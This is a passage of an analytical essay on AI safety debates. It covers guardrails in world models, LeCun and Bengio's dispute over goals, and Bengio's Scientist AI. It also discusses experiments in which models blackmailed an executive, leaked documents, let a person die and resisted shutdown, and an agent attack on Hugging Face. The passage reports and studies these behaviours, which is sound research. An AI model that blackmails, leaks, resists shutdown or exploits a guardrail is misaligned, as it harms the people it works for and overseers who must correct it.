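- Each variable changes from one view to the next by a fixed rule plus independent random noise.
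- Each variable follows a normal distribution, and the rule simply shrinks it towards the average.

The last two conditions can be written as z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η, where z and z′ are a variable in the first and second view, ρ is the correlation between the views, and η is normally distributed noise. If ρ is 0.9 and the network represents z faithfully, its outputs for the two views have a correlation of 0.9. If it represents a quadratic distortion of z, the correlation is 0.9², or 0.81, and for a cubic distortion it is 0.9³, about 0.73. An output whose variation is half faithful and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855. Every distortion lowers the correlation, so training that rewards agreement between the views favours a network without distortion.

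They also prove a converse, that among worlds meeting the first three conditions, only those with normally distributed variables guarantee this kind of recovery. They acknowledge that nobody can tell from observations alone whether the real variables are normally distributed, but argue that variables which add up many small influences tend to be. Independence seems less plausible in a kitchen, where people stand next to open drawers because they have just opened them.

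The remaining rotation can make a guardrail fail. Suppose the world has two true variables, the distance d of the nearest person and the brightness b of the room, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Training might produce these variables rotated by 30 degrees, as r₁ = 0.87d − 0.5b and r₂ = 0.5d + 0.87b. Engineers who assume that r₁ is the distance might write a guardrail that stops the robot when r₁ falls below −0.8. If a person is close (d = −1) and the room is dim (b = −1), then r₁ is −0.37 and the robot does not stop.

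Engineers can fix this if they have some examples labelled with the true distance. The examples would show that d = 0.87r₁ + 0.5r₂, which gives the correct value of −1. This is the most encouraging part of the result for LeCun's safety claim, because a simple formula would be enough to connect a guardrail to the real world. But another training run may produce a different rotation, so engineers would have to find the formula again. That is hard to reconcile with an intrinsic cost that nobody may change, and it is a precise version of the problem Byrnes noticed in 2023.

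The theorem about planning does not remove this step. Klindt and colleagues show that a machine can plan as well with the learned variables as with the true ones, but only for costs that stay the same when the variables are rotated. The straight-line distance to a goal meets this condition, but a rule about people and knives does not, because it depends on particular variables.

#### The robot arm test

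They tested the theory on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints, whose angles are the true variables. In one version, they generated random pairs of joint positions that met the theorem's conditions. In the other, they used recordings of an arm being moved towards targets by a learning program. They measured success with R², the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a linear formula can predict from another set. A perfect match scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

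| Training data | Representation explained by the true angles | First joint read from the representation | Second joint read from the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions, ρ = 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 for both joints together | |
| Goal-directed, 1 frame apart | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Goal-directed, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Goal-directed, 16 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
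| Goal-directed, 64 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Klindt and colleagues emphasise the figure in the first column of results, which never exceeds 0.5 for the goal-directed data. The other two columns matter more for a guardrail, because it has to read the true state from the representation. At the best spacing, the figures in those columns are close to 0.8, which is better than the first column suggests but still well short of 0.95. In the planning tests, the network trained on random positions produced paths about as direct as those planned with the true angles, and the network trained on goal-directed data produced longer ones.

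Suppose the distance between a robot and the nearest person varies with a standard deviation of one metre. An R² of 0.95 leaves a typical error of √0.05, or about 22 centimetres. An R² of 0.78 leaves about 47 centimetres, more than enough to make a distance of 0.5 metres look like a safe 0.8 metres. These are averages over ordinary situations, and the errors may be larger in rare ones. The theorem about imperfect training also bounds only the average error, but a guardrail has to work in the rare situation where somebody is about to get hurt.

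The goal-directed recordings broke several of the conditions at once. The angles did not follow a normal distribution, the two joints moved at different rates, and an angle could jump when a joint reached the end of its range. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the loss came from pursuing goals. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting training data by something close to random exploration. That is easy for a simulated arm but dangerous for a robot holding a knife near people. A careful robot also gathers little experience of blades close to people, so its representation may be least accurate where the guardrail matters most. Simulation could supply the missing cases if the simulated people behave enough like real ones.

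Another test used a world with eight true variables and networks whose representations had space for fewer. The networks kept some variables nearly intact and recovered the others poorly, instead of blurring them all equally. Klindt and colleagues do not know what determines which variables a network keeps. A guardrail about a variable that the network has dropped could not work, however it was worded. The researchers offer a way to detect the problem without knowing the true variables, by checking how evenly the representation uses its space.

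The theorem covers only how a machine represents the current state. To plan, the machine must also learn how its own actions change that state, which Klindt and colleagues leave for future work. *Frozen in a Frame* (October 2026) concerns a possible fault in that part of the design, a "velocity blind spot" in JEPA world models. If such a model cannot reliably detect how fast a robot's arm is moving, it cannot apply LeCun's rule against swinging the arm near people.

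## Should a safe system have goals? LeCun and Bengio in 2026

On 18 February 2026, Bengio and LeCun spoke at a research symposium during the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. According to DQIndia's *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact*, Bengio asked researchers to move from systems that pursue goals and imitate people to models based on scientific reasoning. LeCun presented world models that plan within guardrails.

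LeCun then attacked Bengio's proposal in a post, which the blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* reprints. By his account, Bengio had said that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals would give them drives and desires, and that designers should model them on an idealised human scientist. LeCun disagreed "with the whole premise", because he didn't think any system could do anything useful without an objective. He repeated his 2023 concession that LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe", but he said this was because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He wanted designers instead to build systems that can only fulfil the goals people give them, within guardrails.

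Bengio replied that he objected to hidden, uncontrolled goals, not to goals as such. Balázs Kégl, a machine learning researcher, suggested that the real question was whether goals are explicit or implicit, and Bengio reportedly agreed. Three months earlier, in a talk titled *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), Bengio had similarly said that "the problem is uncontrolled agency."

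Whether LeCun's claim about usefulness is right depends on what he meant by an objective. If he meant a training objective, the claim is no criticism of Bengio's system, which engineers would train to reduce its errors. If he meant a goal that the finished system pursues in the world, the claim is false. A weather forecasting program is useful even though it doesn't try to change the weather. Another example is the world model in LeCun's own design, which only predicts, while a separate cost module supplies the goals.

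LeCun's explanation of why LLMs are unsafe also leaves out the second stage of their training. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post of 11 September 2026, Bengio explains that after a model has learned to imitate text, developers train it by trial and error. They reward answers that human raters like, correct solutions to checkable problems, and tasks completed with software tools. He argues that both stages leave the model with goals, because the people who wrote the text were pursuing goals and a network trained on rewards keeps behaving as if more rewards were coming. As LeCun says, nobody has written an objective into the finished LLM, but it can still act as if it had one, and Kégl's distinction covers both descriptions.

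### What Scientist AI would learn

Bengio and his co-authors proposed Scientist AI in the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the long-term plan is to train both from scratch. Engineers might use GFlowNets, which are networks trained to generate each candidate theory with a probability proportional to its score.

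A later version, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, centres on a neural network they call the Predictor. It takes a context x and a statement y, and outputs a probability that the statement is true:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, D),

where D is the training data. The right-hand side is the Bayesian posterior, the probability you get if you start with a prior probability for every explanation and then update on all the evidence.

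The Predictor would learn from much the same text as an LLM, but a program would first rewrite each source as a statement that is certainly true. The program can record measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, but it records almost everything else as something that somebody said. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that calls its product safe. The program would record that the company said so on a certain date, without recording whether the product is safe.

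Suppose the Predictor starts with an 80 percent probability that the product is safe, and the company then announces that it is. The company would certainly announce this if the product were safe, but there is a 90 percent chance it would also do so if the product were unsafe. The announcement therefore raises the probability only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 82 percent. An LLM trained on the same announcement instead learns to write similar announcements.

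Few statements qualify as facts, so the Predictor would get little direct training in judging whether something is true. Bengio and colleagues therefore require it to include "X is true" among the possible explanations for why somebody wrote X, along with others, such as "the author had something to sell." A component called the Explainer proposes these explanations in ordinary language, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. People could read the explanations behind an answer.

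The Predictor's training must also not depend on the effects of its answers. Engineers fix the data in advance. They may not adjust the network, or choose between trained versions of it, based on what happened after people used its predictions. Bengio compares the resulting Predictor to the laws of physics, which have no preference about what happens to anyone.

### How it would block an action

*AI Safety* describes an agent that proposes to install a software patch, and a Predictor that estimates the likely benefits and harms before the agent may go ahead. To add illustrative numbers, suppose the patch is for a hospital's server, and the hospital allows at most a 1 percent chance of a serious outage. The test log contains a strange error. The error has an 80 percent chance of being trivial, in which case the risk of an outage is 0.5 percent. There is a 20 percent chance that the patch conflicts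 with an older program, in which case the risk is 8 percent. The overall risk is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 8 = 2 percent, so the guardrail blocks the patch. A system that considered only the most likely explanation would have estimated the risk at 0.5 percent and allowed the patch.

If the agent runs more tests and rules out the conflict, the estimate falls to 0.5 percent and the patch goes ahead. Bengio would also have the Predictor classify the claim that the risk is below the limit as true, false or unknown. If the result is "unknown", the system should be cautious and not act.

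A fixed limit causes trouble when doing nothing is dangerous too. Bengio and colleagues compare the chance of harm if the system acts, p₁, with the chance if it abstains, p₀, and block the action if

log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] > α.

If α is log 5, the system may multiply the odds of harm by at most five.

| Proposed action | Risk if it abstains | Risk if it acts | Odds multiplied by | 1% limit | Fivefold limit |
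|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested patch, normal day | 0.2% | 2% | 10 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Tested patch, normal day | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.5 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Untested patch, during a cyberattack | 30% | 2% | 0.05 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Clumsy restart, during a cyberattack | 30% | 40% | 1.6 | Blocked | Allowed |

The comparison with abstaining works better in the third case, where the patch would probably save the server. In the fourth case, it permits an action that makes an outage considerably more likely, so a hospital would want a stricter limit when the risk is already high. Both rules also need to cover whole plans. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.5 percent risk of harm, stays under the 1 percent limit each time but is more than 99 percent likely to cause harm at least once.

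The Predictor does not decide what counts as harm or how much of it is acceptable. Bengio told his audience in 2025 that people should define the red lines, preferably through democratic choice.

### Why Bengio became more hopeful

In January 2026 Bengio told *Fortune* that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). Three years earlier he had felt desperate, with no idea how to fix the problem. He was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, and thought they might do so in a reasonable number of years, before misaligned systems became powerful enough to cause terrible problems. He admitted that few researchers who worry about catastrophe share this belief.

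Bengio credited his change of mind to a line of thinking at LawZero rather than to a single breakthrough. He set out its main idea, that dangerous predictors are extremely rare, in his 2025 talk. If only one move in 100 is good at each turn of a game of Go, and a player needs 100 good moves to win, someone playing at random wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Similarly, a predictor that secretly steered people towards disaster would have to get a long series of answers wrong in just the right way, which is very unlikely to happen by accident.

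Training is not random, of course. Go programs beat the best human players because their training rewards winning. The July 2026 paper deals with this by proving a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group untrained Predictors by how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor after training is at most one in a million. If C is also a billion, the upper limit is 100%, so the formula gives no guarantee.

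Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training never rewards a Predictor for causing anything. This is a good reason to expect a Predictor to differ from Go programs, but they have not measured C or R in a trained system. The mathematics shows only which quantities have to be small, so Bengio's optimism depends on arguments about their size that experiments could still overturn.

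The guarantee also does not cover honest mistakes. If a harmful plan needed 20 wrong safety judgements, and each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of occurring, the probability of all 20 would be 10⁻⁴⁰. But one gap in the data, such as a toxin that nobody has studied, could make all 20 judgements wrong at once. Bengio and colleagues' theorem does not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard, which they treat as a separate question.

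### Could the predictor acquire goals anyway?

One objection starts from instrumental convergence, the argument that Bengio had pressed on LeCun. A system could pursue accurate prediction as a goal, and more computers or a more predictable world would help it. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Predictor would gain nothing from such a plan during training, because it learns from fixed data and is scored on how well its answers fit those data, not on what the answers cause. This answer is strong as long as engineers follow the rules. But they may use later observations to train a successor, and a company that kept whichever successor its customers preferred would be selecting predictors for their effects. The rules forbid such selection, but the company would have a commercial reason to do it.

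Some forecasts affect what they forecast. Suppose depositors will empty a bank if an official forecast says it will probably fail. A published forecast of a 90 percent chance of failure might then prove accurate, but so might one of 5 percent. A system that picks between them is choosing what happens to the bank. Bengio and colleagues would leave this choice to separate code, the scaffold, which applies criteria that people can inspect. The whole system then has a goal, avoiding bank failures, but that goal is explicit, as Kégl's distinction requires.

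A harder objection is that the network might learn something and not report it. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Bengio concedes that he has not fully solved it. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor may fail to report what it has learned but will not be confident about something false. That is nearly enough for a guardrail, since the system doesn't act when it is unsure. Bengio and colleagues add that a hidden planner inside the network would either show up in the readable explanations or have to produce a coherent series of wrong answers, which would worsen the network's training score. They accept that the network could contain beliefs that no sentence expresses.

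When asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said the meaning of the statements could drift during training. He had arguments that this would not happen but could not completely rule it out, and he suggested tests that compare the Predictor's use of words with an ordinary LLM's. Byrnes had found the same weakness in LeCun's design, where a number that once indicated a person's pain might come to indicate something else. Drift is easier to test for in words than in unlabelled numbers, because people already know what a sentence is supposed to mean.

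### Is it useful if it cannot act?

Bengio expects a non-agentic Predictor to help with forecasting and scientific hypotheses, and to check agents' proposed actions. LeCun did not explain why these uses would not count as useful. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives a more detailed criticism. It points out that Bengio and his co-authors accept that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. If so, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system, since the trusted one has similar abilities and probably costs about as much to run. If the guardrail is weaker than the agent, the paper's theorems show that it cannot reliably block every harmful prompt.

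The first half of this dilemma has an answer. Estimating a plan's effects and carrying it out are different jobs, and companies already have agents that carry out plans. The second half is more serious. A guardrail weaker than the agent can protect people only by also blocking whatever it does not understand, which would include many of the agent's best ideas. An agent could also search for proposals that the Predictor misjudges, as the kitchen robot did when it considered 1,000 routes. Bengio said in 2025 that designers will eventually have to build the agents too, so that the agents do not exploit the guardrail, and that he had plans for this. The July paper's guarantee does not cover such attacks.

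The same critics ask why, if the design is trustworthy, one Scientist AI should need another to check the experiments it suggests. But an honest system isn't necessarily harmless. It might correctly identify the most informative experiment on a virus when no one had asked how dangerous that experiment would be.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

An audience member asked Bengio whether a system that can predict what agents do is already capable of agency. He agreed that people could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and carrying out the answer. Anyone who did this would face the problem of instrumental goals again, he said, but would at least know that they were "entering into that game."

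This concession matters because a Predictor good enough to supervise very capable agents would also be good enough to run one. Goldman quotes him saying that companies were investing in agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck." Anyone who owned a Scientist AI would face the same commercial pressure. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their guarantee, and he does not claim that a technical solution is enough. He told *Fortune* that somebody might misuse even a safe method for political reasons, and that LawZero had appointed a board partly to help prevent its work from becoming "a tool of domination". The board, whose members include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, can decide whom LawZero works with, but it cannot control a competitor who reads the published method.

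### The two designs compared

LeCun has long made goals central to his AI designs. In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) described an agent whose objective "drives the system to do what we want", with some parts hardwired and others trainable. In a later lecture, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", a phrase that would also fit Bengio's position.

| | Objective-driven AI | Scientist AI |
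|---|---|---|
| Where the goals are | In the cost module and guardrails, which direct the machine's planning | Outside the Predictor, in code that people can inspect or in the questions they ask |
| What it must learn correctly | The effects of its actions, and the things its guardrails refer to | How likely each harm is, and what the statements mean |
| What happens if it learns this wrongly | The machine carries out a plan that breaks a guardrail in reality | It gives bad advice, or clears another system's harmful action |
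| What its supporters have built | Models that represent and predict video | A theory, with proofs and requirements for a design |

LeCun's and Bengio's designs have more in common than the exchange suggests. Both include a part that predicts consequences but has no goals, another part that selects actions, and a rule that rejects the dangerous ones. Both depend on predicting harm correctly. A Scientist AI's errors are less dangerous while it only advises people, who may notice them. Once it automatically approves an agent's actions, its errors take effect as quickly as those of LeCun's machine.

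LeCun and Bengio differ more in how they express a guardrail. LeCun's rules have to refer to features of a learned representation, which suits quantities engineers can measure, such as distance and speed. Bengio's rules are sentences, so an engineer can at least ask for an estimate of how likely a plan is to humiliate somebody. The estimate may be wrong, but no one has yet explained how to get one from LeCun's system. LeCun's approach has the advantage for robots, which have to react to a swinging door before anyone could describe it in words.

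LeCun is further along than Bengio in building something. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that his company AMI Labs, which investors valued at $3.5 billion, plans to work on industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and health care. He says its V-JEPA models can already flag physically impossible events in videos, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. That is evidence of some understanding of physics, but a guardrail has to recognise events that are possible and harmful. The July paper on Bengio's Scientist AI specifies what the program that rewrites the training data must achieve, but does not give a complete algorithm for it.

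### The same fault, and opposite conclusions about danger

LeCun and Bengio agree that today's LLMs are unsafe by design and that researchers need to replace them. LeCun sees this mainly as a reason to expect better products. In April 2026, he told an audience at Brown University that AI systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and have no concept of how their actions might affect it, the university reports. He thinks systems this limited cannot take over, and he blames the incidents of 2026 on badly built test environments.

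Bengio thinks the fault is already dangerous, and that the misbehaviour could become more severe as models become more capable if developers keep the same training methods. He argued in his September post that a larger model, trained for longer, is better at finding actions that achieve its goals, including goals that nobody chose. He accepts that cybersecurity and regulation matter, but a better test environment would not remove those goals.

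LeCun and Bengio therefore disagree less about how safe LLMs are than about how much an unsafe LLM can do. LeCun's remark at Brown supports caution as well as calm, because an agent that cannot foresee the effects of its actions is harmless only if those effects are small, and companies already let LLMs write code and use other software.

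## What the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show

Companies now let LLMs send email, write code and operate other software, so researchers can test claims that LeCun and his critics could only argue about in 2019. Russell said that a machine might protect itself even if nobody had built it to, and LeCun says that LLMs will not lead to human-level AI. Researchers can learn little about one claim from evidence about the other, because LLMs could resist shutdown without ever reaching human level, or reach it and still shut down whenever asked.

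### Two experiments on self-protection

People who fear losing control of AI often cite two sets of experiments that began in 2025. In the first, which Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes, researchers placed 16 models from several companies in simulated offices. Each model handled a fictional company's email and could send messages without anybody's approval. The researchers ran three main versions, 100 times for each model:

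- The model had orders to promote American interests. It then read that the company was changing course, and that an executive would replace it that day with a model that shared the new aims. The researchers counted how often it blackmailed the executive.
- The model had no assigned goal, and its successor would have the same priorities but do the job better. The researchers again counted blackmail.
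- The model had its goal back and its job was safe. The researchers counted how often it leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival that shared the goal.

| Model | Blackmail: conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
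| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anybody, and only one model leaked documents, in a single run. The conflict and the threat therefore caused the behaviour, although 100 runs without such behaviour are compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent.

GPT-4.1 behaved much as Russell's argument predicts. A machine that only pursues its goal has no reason to resist a successor that will pursue the same goal better, and GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing once the conflict was gone. The same argument doesn't explain Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed the executive in 86 runs out of 100 even though it had no assigned goal to protect. Some models wrote that they doubted the successor really had the same priorities. Others assumed in their written reasoning that the company would suffer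 without them, and a few asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a wish to survive, from bad reasoning or from suspicion of the set-up.

Neither side predicted in 2019 that machines might acquire something like a survival instinct by imitating people. Zador and LeCun had argued that machines would lack this instinct because they never went through natural selection. But LLMs learn from text written by people, who are products of natural selection. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that this text contains the schemes people use to deceive others and gain power, which models can presumably copy. LeCun himself says that LLMs emulate the people who wrote their training text. If he is right, a machine could pick up something like a survival instinct without anybody building it in.

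The leaks support a different part of Russell's case. The models faced no threat of replacement, so they were not protecting themselves, but they still harmed the company in pursuit of a goal. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, in four opposing pairs, and it leaked documents under every one. It did so 84 percent of the time when its goal was individual autonomy and 2 percent when it was to put ethical principles first. The 2 percent figure supports LeCun's expectation that well-chosen terms in an objective would prevent bad behaviour. But the rate was 26 percent when the goal was safe and responsible AI, and an engineer would have struggled to predict that from the wording.

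Anthropic also tested something close to the button in Russell's coffee example. In a scenario it calls extremely contrived, the model could avoid being replaced by letting the executive die. Seven of the ten models in the final comparison let the executive die in more than half their runs.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the other set of experiments, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* as the most comprehensive assessment of its kind. The researchers gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

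Schlatter and colleagues then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. The rate of shutdown resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task, the rate was still 67 percent. It fell to 2 percent only when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. LeCun's expectation that simple safeguards would work was about right for two of the three models. Grok 4 took three attempts, and the testers could keep trying because failures in the test had no serious consequences.

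### A drive to survive, or to finish the job?

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for a more ordinary explanation of Palisade's results. They read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out during the test and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared in Gemini and in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

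Gemini often wrote that the whole situation, including the shutdown notice, might be a puzzle. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that the game will end if you pick up the key. A player might reasonably assume that the real challenge is to get the key without ending the game. A less forgiving reader of their post wrote that someone told to take a maths quiz, and to let anyone who asks take their pen, shouldn't hide the pen.

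Rajamanoharan and Nanda also told the models to shut down only after they had finished the problems, and the models complied every time. For short tasks with a clear end, this supports LeCun's 2019 point, which went unanswered, that a robot can be turned off once it has brought the coffee.

Their explanation is evidence against an innate drive to survive, but it is consistent with Russell's argument. The coffee robot in his example has no such drive either, and it resists being switched off for almost exactly the reason they give for Gemini.

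In the discussion under their post, one of the researchers used the term "narrow instrumental convergence" for cases where a model resists a particular shutdown because it would stop a particular task. He contrasted this with a general tendency, acquired in training, to preserve itself whatever the task, and he no longer thought that Palisade's test provided much evidence of that tendency. A critic replied that he had only ever worried about the narrow kind. If staying on helps with most tasks, the critic argued, a model that works this out afresh each time will protect itself most of the time, even without a lasting desire to survive.

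Their main disagreement was about correction, as LeCun's and Russell's had been. The researcher thought that avoiding the worst outcomes becomes fairly tractable if people can state their constraints in ordinary language and models obey them. He expected better models to understand such constraints better. The critic answered that nobody can list in advance every action that might be useful to a model but that people would hate. He thought an instruction about shutdown would not stop the model from reporting its user to the government. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had acknowledged in their post that their clearer instructions would probably not generalise far.

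The results also differ between settings, and nobody has fully explained why. According to Thorstad, the Google DeepMind team found no resistance when they told models that a more capable system was about to replace them. Anthropic's second version gave Gemini 2.5 Pro much the same reason for its replacement, and the model blackmailed the executive in 78 of 100 runs. One likely difference is that Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models directly, whereas the models in Anthropic's test read about their replacement in other people's email. An agent at work will often learn of plans from such messages. Anthropic also found that models often disobeyed direct orders to avoid the harmful behaviour.

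All these models got their goals from a prompt, which another prompt can override. Another reader of the Google DeepMind post wanted a test in which shutdown conflicts with a goal the model learned in training. One of the researchers expected stronger resistance in that case. He pointed out that models already try hard to resist user instructions that conflict with their training, such as instructions to be racist.

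### What such tests can prove

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compare research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and many scientists thought that conversation with animals was close. The psychologist Herb Terrace later reviewed videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been cueing the signs. In his longest "sentence", which had 16 signs, Nim repeatedly demanded an orange.

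Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the work on AI. Researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, omit control conditions, have no clear theory of what they are looking for, and use words such as "scheming" that imply a mind behind the behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

Their criticism applies to Anthropic's study more on cueing than on controls. Anthropic did run controls, and the lack of misbehavior in them is among its most informative results. But its researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and they removed harmless options, for example by making the rest of the board unreachable. Anthropic discloses this and adds that models preferred ethical means when they had any. The 96 percent blackmail rate therefore comes from a situation built to produce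 blackmail, and it provides almost no evidence of how often an office assistant would attempt it. When it published the results, Anthropic knew of no such case outside the laboratory.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested a mundane explanation against a more dramatic one, as Summerfield and colleagues recommend. But they relied partly on the model's written reasoning, which can leave out what influenced its answer. Summerfield and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers slipped models a hint to an exam question. The hint frequently changed the answer, but the written reasoning mentioned it in only 20 to 30 percent of cases. Gemini's remarks about a puzzle may therefore not be the reason it acted as it did. Anthropic's results also point the other way. When Anthropic asked Claude to judge whether it was in a test, Claude misbehaved more when it wrote that the situation was real.

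Thorstad accepts that some present models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will too. He denies that we can learn much from this about situations where a machine's actions would lead to catastrophe. He argues that Palisade used a single task that could not hurt anybody, and that clearer instructions removed the effect. He adds that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, one of thirteen models. This last point is weaker than the others because it holds only after Schlatter and colleagues had told the models to comply. Before that, the three models that resisted most were the most capable.

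Zador and LeCun had argued that machines would have no drive to protect themselves unless somebody put it there. A few clear counterexamples from tests, even tests set in an artificial office, are enough to refute that and to establish Russell's claim that self-protection can arise from an ordinary task. The claim that AI will resist shutdown so capably that humanity loses control needs far more evidence, and nobody has produced it in a laboratory.

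### One attack, two readings

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 extended the dispute from laboratory tests to a real incident. LeCun told Forlini that it was a preventable failure to isolate agents that were doing what people had asked. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible. Others saw the attack as a warning. Forlini reports that an OpenAI safety researcher shared LeCun's low opinion of cybersecurity at AI companies, but considered this weak security a main reason AI may do "great harm to the world."

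LeCun's claim that the incident was preventable fits his view that competent engineers can contain AI. But his claim that the agents were doing what they had been asked fits Russell's view that a machine could do great damage by following orders, with no malice or wish to dominate.

It is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim in February 2026 that LLMs are unsafe because they have no objectives and merely imitate people. If that is true, an LLM agent that attacks a company cannot be carrying out an objective. LeCun's best reply is his July 2025 remark that an LLM's only objective is the one in the user's prompt, which specifies very little. But then an agent given a prompt does have an objective, and a badly specified one. Russell described such a machine in 2019, and LeCun can no longer reply that the description does not fit LLMs.

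He could instead say that the agents were imitating human hackers. That would let him keep the claim about objectives, but it would mean the agents were not doing "exactly" what they had been asked.

In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun explained recent attacks on South Korean financial companies in much the same way, according to JRJ's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026). He blamed holes in the sandboxes and firms that use AI agents without knowing enough about cybersecurity. He also said that users can trick LLMs into breaking their rules and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain the models completely. In 박's report on the same event, he said that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that fine-tuning helps but sometimes fails.

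LeCun's proposed remedy is his objective-driven design. Until somebody builds it, companies will be running agents that he thinks cannot be fully constrained, in sandboxes he considers badly made. He expected the better-funded defenders to win in the long run, as he had at the Munk Debate, and added that they share what they learn more openly than attackers do. In July, however, the victim was smaller and had less money than the company that owned the agents.

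### The Riemann hypothesis

The evidence on LeCun's other claim, that LLMs are a dead end, changed on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, apart from some trivial ones, have a real part of 1/2.

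Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, spent the next day checking it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies four things:

1. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted earlier, is correct.
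2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors, as dozens of people have found.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several independent proof checkers, some in other programming languages, accept the proof.

Point 3 matters because a program cannot check whether somebody has proved the famous problem or an easier one with the same name. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked the proof himself. According to the summary in unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), his records show that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for one important family of related functions, but not for every family that mathematicians care about.

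The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The listing reflects its rules rather than doubt about the proof. The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a further two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the institute could not award the prize before late 2028. Computers have verified the proof and specialists in formal proof have certified it, but mathematicians have not yet fully understood it.

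People may need a long time to work through the argument. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

Claude's share of the credit is less certain than the proof. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, one step of which does not work for whole numbers. By his account, he found a chain of transformations to replace that step, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, quote him telling readers that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. Nobody outside has confirmed this division of labour,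 and International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that he didn't say which version of Claude he used.

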